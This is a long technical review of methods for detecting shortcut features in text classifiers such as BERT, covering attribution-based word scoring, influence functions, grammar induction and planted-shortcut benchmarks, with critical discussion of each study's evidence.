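Wang and colleagues compared two pairs of datasets. The first pair was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and restaurant reviews from Yelp. The second was Amazon reviews of kitchen products and Amazon reviews of electronics. One of the shortcuts they found in the kitchen reviews was "Cuisinart", a brand of appliances. The numbers for "Cuisinart" below are made up to show the calculation.

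The method starts by ranking words by their importance to a BERT classifier. For token $j$ in review $i$, $a_i^j$ is the attention weight that the marker token at the start of the text gives it in the last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel sets of weights. The method multiplies this by the model's confidence and adds a minus sign if the prediction is negative:

$$\tilde a_i^j = \begin{cases} \;\;\,a_i^j\, p_i^{\text{pos}} & \text{if the model predicts positive} \\ -a_i^j\, p_i^{\text{neg}} & \text{if it predicts negative} \end{cases}$$

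If "Cuisinart" gets a weight of 0.10 in a review that the model labels positive with 95% confidence, it scores 0.095 there. The average over all occurrences of word $t$ is $\bar a_t$, and the importance of the word is

$$\hat I_t = \log \frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_{u} \bar a_u} - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for rare words. Without the penalty, a word that happened to get a lot of attention in two reviews could top the list. If "Cuisinart" occurs 200 times and has a 0.001 share of the total, then with $\lambda = 8$ its importance is $-6.91 - 1.51 = -8.42$.

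Next, the method computes the same score with the same model on the second dataset, rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts:

$$D_t = \tilde I_t^{A} - \tilde I_t^{B}$$

Suppose the raw scores run from $-18$ to $-8$ on both datasets. "Cuisinart" then has a rescaled score of 0.96 on the kitchen reviews. If it occurs only three times in the electronics reviews, with a share of 0.0002, its raw score there is $-8.52 - 5.77 = -14.29$, which rescales to 0.37. The difference of 0.59 puts it near the top of the list of suspect words. "Great" might score 0.97 and 0.95, and would drop off the list because the difference is only 0.02.

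"Delicious" would also score much higher on restaurant reviews than on film reviews, though it is genuine. The last step is meant to remove such words. It replaces each word with synonyms from WordNet, DBpedia and a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, in every review that contains the word, and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. Replacing "delicious" with "tasty" should make little difference, because the model should treat both as praise. If replacing "Cuisinart" lowers accuracy from 98% to 94%, the model probably relied on the name, and the word stays on the list. In a real example from Wang and colleagues, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about bread going mouldy changed the model's prediction from negative to positive.

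In the published formulas, the logarithm is undefined for a word with a negative average, so, taken literally, the method finds shortcuts towards only one of the two labels. The most important words that Wang and colleagues list for SST-2 are indeed all words of praise, such as "terrific" and "impeccable". The main text divides by the number of tokens in the whole dataset, while the algorithm listing averages over a word's own occurrences, as above. The penalty makes sense only with the listing's version, because dividing by the size of the dataset already gives rare words low scores.

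The penalty also affects the comparison between datasets. In the "Cuisinart" example, it accounts for almost three quarters of the drop in the raw score. A large difference may therefore show only that a word is rare in the second dataset, not that the model attends less to it there.

### How many of the words were shortcuts

Three crowd workers judged each word on the list. They saw about five sentences containing the word and said whether it determined the sentiment in most of them. If they said no, the word counted as a shortcut. The table shows the share of shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

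| Dataset | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These precision figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Most English words do not determine the sentiment of a sentence, so a list of 50 random words would probably have a precision close to 1. Precision will rise whenever the method replaces sentiment words with other words, even if the model doesn't rely on those words. Wang and colleagues partly address this by reporting the average importance of the confirmed shortcuts, which was still 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on SST-2 after the last step. But that importance comes from attention weights, and researchers disagree about how reliable those are.

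Comparing datasets, the main idea of the method, helped little with film reviews. It raised precision on SST-2 from one word in 50 to two, and the synonym test produced the rest of the improvement. In kitchen reviews, spurious words were easy to find even before the comparison, because the most important words already included "utensils", "thermometer" and "Pyrex".

Replacing attention with integrated gradients gave similar precision, at 0.34 on SST-2 and 0.60 on Yelp. Similar precision does not show that the two methods found the same words, or that either is faithful. Changing the penalty $\lambda$ from 4 to 10 replaced 22 of the top 50 words, so this setting matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe the method as not very sensitive to it.

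Wang and colleagues also tested the method on biographies of surgeons and physicians. Pruthi and colleagues had built this dataset in 2020 by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that words such as "she" and "his" would predict the occupation. Six of the method's top ten words were gender words ("ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his"), and nine of the 12 words on Pruthi and colleagues' list were in the top 50. This is better evidence than the crowd workers' judgements, because the dataset was designed to make models use these words. However, Wang and colleagues do not name a second dataset of biographies, so it is unclear whether the comparison step contributed to this result.

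### Masking the shortcuts

Wang and colleagues then masked the human-confirmed shortcuts during training, at test time or both. When they trained on one kind of review and tested on another, masking in training changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. On kitchen reviews that contained a shortcut, it corrected about 24% of the errors. (The published figure is 0.24, which must be a proportion, since 0.24% of the errors would be less than one review.) But accuracy on all the reviews with shortcuts stayed at 99.15%, so masking must have caused about as many errors as it fixed.

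The largest effect was on the biographies. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Masking | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Training and test | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Wang and colleagues present the drop in the accuracy gap from 5.48 to 0.86 points as a gain in fairness. It came almost entirely from a 7.1-point fall in accuracy for women, while accuracy for men also fell slightly. When they masked the words in both training and testing, so that the model never saw them, most of the gap remained, so the masked words cannot explain most of it. Other words in the biographies may reveal gender, or the women's biographies may be easier to classify.

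### Where the method can go wrong

The method cannot find a shortcut that works in both datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava object that it needs a reference dataset without the pattern, which rarely exists when the pattern comes from a shared way of collecting data. For example, "no" predicts contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so the method would class the word as genuine if it compared those two datasets.

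There is also little evidence that differences in attribution between datasets identify the words that make a model fail on new data. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, measured how much average integrated gradients changed between four kinds of text: film, product and hotel reviews, and tweets. They expected larger changes to accompany larger performance losses, but the correlations for three versions of the measure were 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04. Restricting the comparison to words found in both datasets left mostly general sentiment words and removed the domain-specific words that they suspected. With only 12 pairs of datasets, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It also summarised the whole vocabulary in one number, whereas Wang and colleagues look for individual words.

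The synonym test has better support. The 13 patterns that failed Ravuru and Srivastava's editing test on film reviews were sentiment words, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because the edited reviews still expressed the same sentiment. If a model has learned what such a word means, its predictions should stay stable when a synonym replaces it.

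Equivalent words are hard to find. "Keep loaf I made fresh" is not good English, so the odd phrasing, rather than a shortcut, may have changed the prediction. Another of Wang and colleagues' examples replaces "iPhone" with "ipod", a different product. A shortcut can also look like a genuine word, because a model that has learned to rely on "burgers" may treat "hamburgers" the same way. Measuring accuracy can hide an effect too, since replacing a shortcut corrects some predictions and spoils others. Counting the changed predictions would avoid this.

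The crowd workers' verdicts are also somewhat uncertain. The workers agreed fairly well (an intraclass correlation of 0.72), and showing them every sentence instead of about five gave the same verdict for 84% of a batch of 25 words. But they had to give one verdict per word, and a word such as "cannot", which is on the list of confirmed shortcuts for Yelp, can decide the sentiment of one sentence and be irrelevant in another.

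### Learning the distinction from labelled words

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had earlier trained a classifier to recognise spurious words from human-labelled examples. They define a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. To estimate this, they look for a natural experiment in the dataset. For each sentence $s$ that contains the word $w$, they find the sentence $s^*$ with the most similar context but a different word in that place, and compare the labels (1 for positive, −1 for negative):

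$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences with the word. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so this pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin". Both were positive, so the pair adds 0.

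Good matches are often hard to find in a small dataset, so Wang and Culotta also gave their word classifier information such as how similar the matched contexts were. They trained it on 264 labelled words from film reviews, 219 from Kindle reviews, and just over 100 from each of two toxicity datasets.

They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 when they trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.70 to 0.74 when they trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task. This is a stricter test than the one Wang and colleagues used, because every word was strongly correlated with a label and the score has a known baseline.

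Wang and Culotta also took a simple word-count model and removed the words that their classifier scored as most likely to be spurious. On sentences where a shortcut pointed to the wrong label, the model's AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. On sentences where the shortcut pointed to the right label, it fell by about 20 points. The second kind of sentence is more common, so overall performance got worse.

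### Watching words move during fine-tuning

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares a word's nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns the task. This requires neither labelled words nor a second dataset. In SST-2, for example, 92% of the sentences with "spielberg" are positive. Before fine-tuning, the word's neighbours in RoBERTa included "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "goldberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite", "remarkable" and "lasting", which shows that the model had come to represent the name as a word of praise.

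Their spurious score measures this change:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big|f^*(\mathcal N_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(\mathcal N_i^{\text{after}})\big|$$

$\mathcal N_i$ is the word's $i$-th nearest neighbour, $K$ is 100, and $f^*$ is the probability that a reference model assigns to the positive (or toxic) label when that neighbour is its only input. "Excellent" should score low because its neighbours were already positive.

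Chew and colleagues first tested the score on product reviews filtered so that every review with "movie" was negative and every review with "book" was positive. "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on these reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. The score for "film", which they had not tied to a label, was 0.03 in both cases. Limiting how far the model's weights could move during fine-tuning raised accuracy on unfiltered reviews containing "movie" or "book" from 53.3% to 91.3%. This result supports their view that the change in the embedding space is part of how the model learns the shortcut.

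This test used a reference model trained on unfiltered data, which is not available when the shortcuts are unknown. For natural shortcuts, Chew and colleagues used the fine-tuned model itself as the reference, so the model used to identify shortcuts may itself have learned them. On SST-2, annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50 words, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues, though the two figures are not directly comparable. Chew and colleagues' annotators judged each word without seeing it in a sentence, and they confirmed "not" as spurious, although it often reverses the sentiment of a review.

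### Is every word-label correlation spurious?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) rejects the distinction between genuine and spurious words. It argues that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. "Amazing" appears in negated and sarcastic sentences as well as sincere ones, and a competent reader decides from the whole sentence. If "amazing" predicts a good review in some dataset, that is a fact about how often reviewers use it sincerely, not about the language. By the paper's definition, "amazing" is therefore as spurious as "Spielberg". The paper accepts that a developer who only wants accurate labels for film reviews may still benefit from relying on "amazing".

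They model how such correlations arise. Suppose that a word is equally common with two labels, but that a writer discards an example containing it with probability $r$ whenever the label is negative, and draws another. For every positive example that survives, $1 - r$ negative ones do, so the positive share among examples with the word becomes

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

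If writers discard half of the negative examples from an evenly split set, two thirds of the remaining examples are positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce this share and only makes the correlation easier to detect.

To detect it, Gardner and colleagues compute

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of a word's $n$ occurrences that have a given label and $p_0$ is the share expected by chance, which is one third in SNLI. If 40% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, $z$ is 1.4 with 100 occurrences and 14 with 10,000. After correcting for the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, the threshold is about 5. Many ordinary words exceed it, including "for" and "to" for neutral hypotheses and "there" for entailment.

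Models seem to pick up these weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI classifier single-word inputs. Its average probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. They acknowledge that such inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the words in real sentences.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlation with the label is the wrong criterion for calling a word spurious. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" will fail among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. A word can also affect the label without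 correlating with it. If negated and plain phrases were equally common in good and bad reviews, neither "wasn't" nor "amazing" would predict the label, yet changing either would reverse the sentiment. Such balance almost never occurs, so nearly every word correlates with some label. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can show which correlations are a problem.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities from the study of causation to divide the words usually called spurious into two groups. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word in an example would change the example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would give it the first example's label. "Spielberg" is low on both, while "not" is high on necessity and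 low on sufficiency. A reader needs the "not" in "The differential will not grow" to tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise, but adding "not" to a random hypothesis rarely produces a contradiction.

These two kinds of feature need different tests. A model should ignore a change of director, so researchers can test for a shortcut by replacing the name. Removing "not" should matter to the model, so a changed prediction there isn't evidence of a shortcut. To find out whether a model relies on "not" alone, researchers have to keep the word and change its context, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap, another feature that is necessary but not sufficient. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time in HANS and 93.6% in MNLI. Some of the errors on HANS therefore probably reflect its unusual sentence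 structures rather than a reliance on overlap.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model but doubt that removing correlations between words and labels would solve the problem. They give an example of four training texts in which every word is already balanced: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the same problem would return with longer phrases, and a dataset balanced for every combination of words would leave a model nothing to learn. *RAZOR* (2024), by Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, takes roughly the approach they doubt. It uses a language model to rewrite training texts until their surface features are similar across labels, without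 sorting words into genuine and spurious.

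## Finding shortcuts that word scores miss

Most of the methods above score words one at a time. This works for a single-word shortcut such as "Spielberg", but some shortcuts consist of several words or a relation between them. In film reviews, "10" appears in both praise ("10/10") and criticism ("2/10"), so counting it reveals little about ratings. Word overlap is even harder to detect this way. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so the hypothesis word with the highest attribution score is always an overlapping word, whether or not the model used the overlap.

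Researchers have looked for such shortcuts in the training examples that shaped a prediction, and in dataset statistics that cover longer patterns.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's prediction would change if one training example were missing. The exact answer requires deleting the example and retraining, which is impractical for thousands of examples. The estimate instead asks how the model's parameters $\theta$ would shift if the example had slightly more weight in training, and how that shift would affect the prediction. For a training example $z_i$ and a test input $x$, the score is

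$$I(z_i, x) = \nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}(x)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where $L(z_i)$ is the loss on the training example and $L_{\hat y}(x)$ is the loss on the test input, taking the model's own prediction as the label. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from $z_i$ also made the model more confident about $x$, and the score is usually positive. $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average training loss. It corrects for the fact that parameters move further in directions where this loss is nearly flat.

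The formula is guaranteed to be accurate only if the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and training reaches its lowest point. BERT meets neither condition, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, checked the scores by retraining. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", and computed influence scores for 30 HANS pairs. Removing the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction lowered the retrained model's confidence in that prediction by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. For film-review sentiment, the corresponding drops were 6.0% and 1.7%. These results show that the scores can identify groups of a thousand examples that matter, but not that the scores correctly rank the top few, which are the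 ones a person would read.

One HANS pair has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. The training example that most supported this prediction had the same sentence, "Because you're having fun", as both premise and hypothesis. Another supporting example paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". None of the top examples that Han and colleagues list shows how passive sentences work, but in all of them, including those that counted against the prediction, the premise and hypothesis share words.

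To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues plotted the word overlap of every training pair against its influence on a given test pair. If overlap matters, it should be high among the training pairs with the most positive and most negative influence, which gives a U-shaped curve. They fitted a parabola and used its quadratic coefficient as the measure. The coefficient averaged 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.0007 for ordinary MNLI pairs. When they added "not" to the hypotheses of HANS entailments, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the one for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

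However, the coefficient was almost the same for HANS pairs that the model labelled as entailment (0.00328) and as non-entailment (0.00330). The model presumably did not follow the rule "overlap means entailment" when it labelled pairs as non-entailment, so a high coefficient cannot show that this rule decided a prediction. Han and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the overlap in those pairs. They warn that finding a feature in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model exploited it.

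The method is slow and leaves much of the work to people. Scoring the 10,000 training examples for a single test input took about ten minutes on one GPU, even though Han and colleagues trained only the classification head and the last four of BERT's twelve layers. Someone then has to read the top examples and guess what they have in common. The quadratic measure works only for a feature that someone already suspects.

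### Retrieval by similarity

A method that needs much less computation retrieves the training examples that the model represents most similarly to the test input. It compares the vectors that enter the classification head, by distance or cosine similarity. Similar examples may not have influenced the prediction, so Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested how well similarity substitutes for measuring influence in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They took HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment, retrieved the top training example for each, and measured the word overlap between that example's premise and hypothesis.

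| Retrieval method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Influence function | 0.43 |
| Relative influence | 0.55 |
| Similarity in the trained classifier | 0.56 |
| Similarity in a general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.38–0.39 |

The plain influence function did little better than chance because it kept returning the same high-loss training examples for different test inputs. Relative influence avoids this by using a cosine, so examples with large gradients do not dominate.

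In the last row, the general-purpose encoder did not return pairs with high overlap when searching for texts similar to HANS pairs, even though HANS pairs overlap completely. The trained classifier therefore seems to represent overlap more strongly than an ordinary similarity measure would, as expected if training had taught it the shortcut.

Similarity was less reliable than the influence function at finding the examples that caused a prediction. Removing the 500 top-ranked training examples and retraining lowered the probability of the original MNLI prediction by 0.27 when examples were ranked by distance and by 0.41 when they were ranked by the influence function. For sentiment, the drops were about equal, at 0.54 and 0.53.

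Influence functions can take far longer to compute than similarity search. Storing BERT's full Hessian would take about 12 petabytes, so software approximates its effect, usually for only some of the layers. Using the top five layers, Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per test sentence, or six days for the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. Similarity search took about 0.2 seconds for all 1,821. An influence function restricted to the last layer, the version in the table, took under a hundredth of a second per sentence.

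### Highlighting words in the training examples

Retrieved examples can be long, and it is often unclear why they mattered. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a second paper by the same four researchers, combines retrieval with attribution scores in a method called training-feature attribution. The method finds influential training examples, then computes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the words in them to highlight those that made each example influential.

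Bacha and George (2025) extend training-feature attribution to images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They show what the method should return using a linear model with two input features. Only one training example has a nonzero second feature, and in the test input only the second feature is nonzero. Retrieval correctly assigns the whole prediction to that training example, and training-feature attribution also identifies the second feature within it.

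This helps with word overlap because ordinary training hypotheses contain some words from the premise and some new ones. If the highlights fall mainly on the shared words, overlap is probably what made the example influential. In tests on HANS, the top word was a shared one in 72% to 81% of cases with retrieval by similarity, but only 38% to 40% with retrieval by relative influence and 17% with random choice.

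When a shortcut consists of particular words, the method counts which words come up most often across the influential examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this on numerical ratings in IMDB film reviews. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and chose 100 test reviews that contained a rating. Replacing each rating with its opposite (1 with 9, for example) changed 34% of the predictions, so the model used ratings. Relative influence combined with gradients put a rating number among its top five words for 98% of the reviews, compared with 78% for integrated gradients applied to the test review alone.

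The gap is weaker evidence for the new method than it seems. Other combinations of retrieval and highlighting methods ranged from 48% to 99%, so the result depends heavily on which ones are combined. The ordinary attribution methods also used a weak setting, averaging the entries of each word's gradient vector, which lets positive and negative values cancel. Integrated gradients still succeeded 78% of the time, so word scores usually found this shortcut, because the number in a rating is a single token.

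Word scores missed a problem in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the influential training examples often had the same form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then reworded the test questions. Changing them to "Is X and Y the same?" changed 10% of the predictions, although the correct answers stayed the same. Changing them to "Is X different from Y?" reversed only 23% of the predictions, although it should have reversed all of them. The model was evidently not using the meaning of "different" properly. This problem is not quite a shortcut, because the question form did not predict either answer in the dataset.

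In a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, the method returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" for misclassified tweets. Masking "white" changed a third of the predictions, while masking a random word changed 1.8%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count all six as artifacts, but "white trash" is an insult, so at least two of them may be real evidence of offensiveness. Highlighting whole phrases would have been more useful here than listing single words. Ordinary attribution scores also found several suspicious tokens, including "@" and "you".

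Nine graduate students then tried to find planted shortcuts in film reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had inserted neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" into positive training reviews, replaced names in those reviews with six common first names, or tied male and female pronouns to opposite labels. Each student worked on three tasks, each with a different method and kind of shortcut, and saw ten misclassified reviews per task. They could also test the model on their own texts.

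| Explanation shown | Shortcuts identified | Minutes per task | Model queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 8.2 | 22.1 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 10.1 | 28.6 |

Plain training examples clearly failed, and most of the students who saw them gave up early. The difference between the other two methods is much less certain, because the study had nine participants and paired methods with shortcuts at random. All the planted cues were also single words, while Bastings and colleagues planted two-token shortcuts in the same year. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that such studies cover only extreme cases, in which the cue's link to the label is unusually strong.

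Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the method's biggest limitation to be its need for a good validation set. The method explains individual predictions, so someone has to supply texts on which the shortcut matters, preferably ones where the shortcut fails. In the tests on ratings and word overlap, they could choose such texts because they already knew the shortcut.

### Learning a grammar of the dataset

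Dataset statistics avoid this problem because they need no test inputs, but someone has to choose which patterns to count. There are too many possible phrases to count them all, and phrases cannot express a relation between two sentences. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) uses an induced grammar to define the patterns.

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences from symbols. One symbol might produce a noun phrase, and another might produce a rating such as "4/10". In a probabilistic grammar, every rule has a probability, and a sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to build it. Friedman and colleagues fixed the number of symbols at 96 and used a neural network to fit the rule probabilities so that the training sentences were as likely as possible. They did not use the labels or write any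 rules. They then found the most likely way to build each sentence, which forms a tree, and treated every branch, together with its words, as a possible pattern.

For each pattern, $Z$ is 1 if the text contains it and 0 otherwise. They ranked the patterns by mutual information with the label $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} \sum_y p(y,z)\,\log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

LMI has the same form as the term of this sum for a single label and a word that is present. Mutual information also includes the other labels and the texts without the pattern. Finally, they grouped the top patterns by the symbol that produced them and by their most common label.

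In IMDB reviews, one symbol produced nearly all the ratings, including star ratings and letter grades such as "my grade: d", which a search for numbers out of ten would have missed. The group with "4/10" and "3/10" occurred in 429 reviews, 96.8% of them negative. Another group, with running times such as "30 minutes" and "2 hours", occurred in 1,412 reviews, 76.7% of them negative.

For sentence pairs, the grammar builds both sentences from a single tree whose leaves are pairs of words. The leaf "standing/sitting" means one word replaces the other, and a leaf with an empty slot means a word was added or deleted. In SNLI, this produced a group of opposite or incompatible verbs, such as "standing/sitting" and "walking/running". This group occurred in 695 training sentence pairs, 92.6% of which were contradictions.

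To see whether classifiers use such patterns, Friedman and colleagues compared accuracy on validation examples that have the pattern and its usual label with accuracy on counterexamples, which have the pattern but a different label. The table shows BERT's results for the verb pattern and two simpler versions of it. One requires only that the two verbs appear somewhere in the premise and hypothesis, and the other depends only on the hypothesis.

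| Version of the pattern | Training pairs | Contradictions | BERT, usual label | BERT, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs aligned by the grammar | 695 | 93% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Verbs anywhere in the pair | 1,322 | 84% | 97.8% | 68.2% |
| Hypothesis verb only | 13,292 | 46% | 93.1% | 82.6% |

The aligned pattern is the rarest but predicts both the label and BERT's errors best. A list of single words would have contained only the weak version in the last row. On Quora question pairs, however, adding alignment to word pairs made almost no difference.

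The 55.6% comes from very few examples, probably about a dozen, because the training set has only 50 counterexamples to the verb pattern and the validation set is a quarter of its size. Some may also be mislabeled. A change from "standing" to "sitting" is also often genuine evidence of a contradiction, if both verbs describe the same person at the same time.

Friedman and colleagues therefore also edited examples so that a pattern pointed to the wrong label. In one example, the premise is about two black dogs on a beach, and the hypothesis is that the dogs are playing with a ball. Changing "a ball" to "a white ball" introduces the opposites "black" and "white" but no contradiction, because they describe different things. BERT's prediction wrongly changed to "contradiction" for 71.1% of the 281 examples edited this way. They tried several edits on some examples and counted an error if any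 edit caused one, so the rate for a single edit would be lower. Still, this is better evidence than the counterexamples, because BERT classified the same pairs correctly before the edits.

Doubling the length of both sentences multiplies the computation by 64, so Friedman and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths multiply to less than 225, such as two sentences of 14 words. About 80% of SNLI meets this limit. Training and parsing on 64,000 pairs took 12 to 24 hours on four GPUs. This method requires less reading than influence functions, because a person looks through a few dozen groups, names them and decides which are undesirable once per dataset rather than once per prediction.

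The code-based rules of Ravuru and Srivastava can also measure length or count list items. On a dataset of toxic comments, the ten single words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults. The rules also covered mentions of six of the eight demographic groups labeled in the dataset. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by these rules gave 71.8% accuracy on the worst group, versus 64.8% when the single words were used. With another retraining method, the single words gave 69.3% and the rules 66.0%, so richer patterns do not always lead to a better model.

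Only one MNLI rule failed the editing test for both BERT and RoBERTa, even though it had an odds ratio of 10 with its associated label. The rule matches examples with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis.

### Style and topic

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that such rules cannot capture topic and style. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) chose these features in advance and tested them in misinformation detection. They used existing classifiers to label each text's style as subjective or neutral and to sort topics into two groups. Then they selected training texts in which style or topic was associated with the "real" or "fake" label, and test texts in which the association was reversed. They trained a control model on a random sample of the same size.

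The detector was a small network on top of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, with DeBERTa's weights kept fixed. When topic was the shortcut, the detector's accuracy was lower than the control's on 12 of 16 datasets, the same on two and higher on two. The largest drop was on Tianchi, a collection of news articles, where accuracy fell from 80.7% to 35.1%. When style was the shortcut, accuracy was lower on eight datasets, the same on five and higher on three.

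The individual figures are unreliable because the test sets had between 2 and 92 texts and Wan and colleagues report the best of five runs. The largest drop in the style experiment was on factual claims made from a question-answering dataset, where accuracy fell from 97.8% to 14.1%. But the control model scored only 48.9% on the same dataset in the topic experiment, and detectors generally did little better than guessing on it, so the 97.8% is suspicious. The experiments also created the association between style or topic and the label by selecting texts. They show that a detector can learn style or topic from natural writing, but not that doing so helps on the original datasets. In most of those, real and fake texts had similar distributions of both.

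A second experiment gives clearer evidence that detectors can learn style. Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the texts in a formal or informal tone. They again paired each tone with a label in training and reversed that pairing in the test. DeBERTa's average accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 6.7%, far below chance, so its predictions must have followed the tone almost every time. The rewriting itself did little harm, since detectors trained and tested on rewritten texts without the pairing performed about as well as before. The accuracy of two language models that classified the texts without any training for the task hardly changed, staying between 54% and 59%. Wan and colleagues call these models robust, but the models never saw the biased training data, so they could not have learned the shortcut from it.

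Training the detectors takes little computing because DeBERTa's weights stay fixed, though rewriting thousands of texts adds to the total. People don't need to read through patterns, but they have to name the style or topic beforehand and find a classifier or a prompt for it, so a stylistic shortcut that nobody suspects would remain hidden.

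## Testing attribution methods on planted shortcuts

Most of the methods above depend on attribution scores, and normally nobody knows whether those scores are right. A developer can't tell which words decided a prediction by reading BERT's parameters, of which there are about 109 million. Researchers have therefore judged attribution methods against substitutes for the truth, such as the words people mark as important, or how much deleting the top-ranked words changes the prediction. Bastings and colleagues note that these substitutes have led to conflicting recommendations. People will mark "awful" even if the model relied on "eastwood", and deleting words produces broken texts that the model never saw in training.

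Bastings and colleagues instead planted shortcuts in the training data, so that they knew which tokens a good method should rank first.

### How the test works

"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" plants a shortcut in the SST-2 film-review sentences, using made-up tokens such as "zeroa" and "onea" that it adds to BERT's vocabulary. It copies some of the training sentences, inserts the tokens at random positions in the copies and sets the label by a fixed rule, whatever the sentence means. These extra examples make the training set 20% larger.

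Bastings and colleagues tried three rules. In the single-token shortcut, "zeroa" always means negative and "onea" always means positive. In the token-in-context shortcut, these tokens decide the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both tokens must be present, and the one that comes first decides the label. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is negative because "zeroa" comes first. The two-token rules imitate natural shortcuts such as the rating "3 out of 10". For these rules, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples and left the labels unchanged, so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

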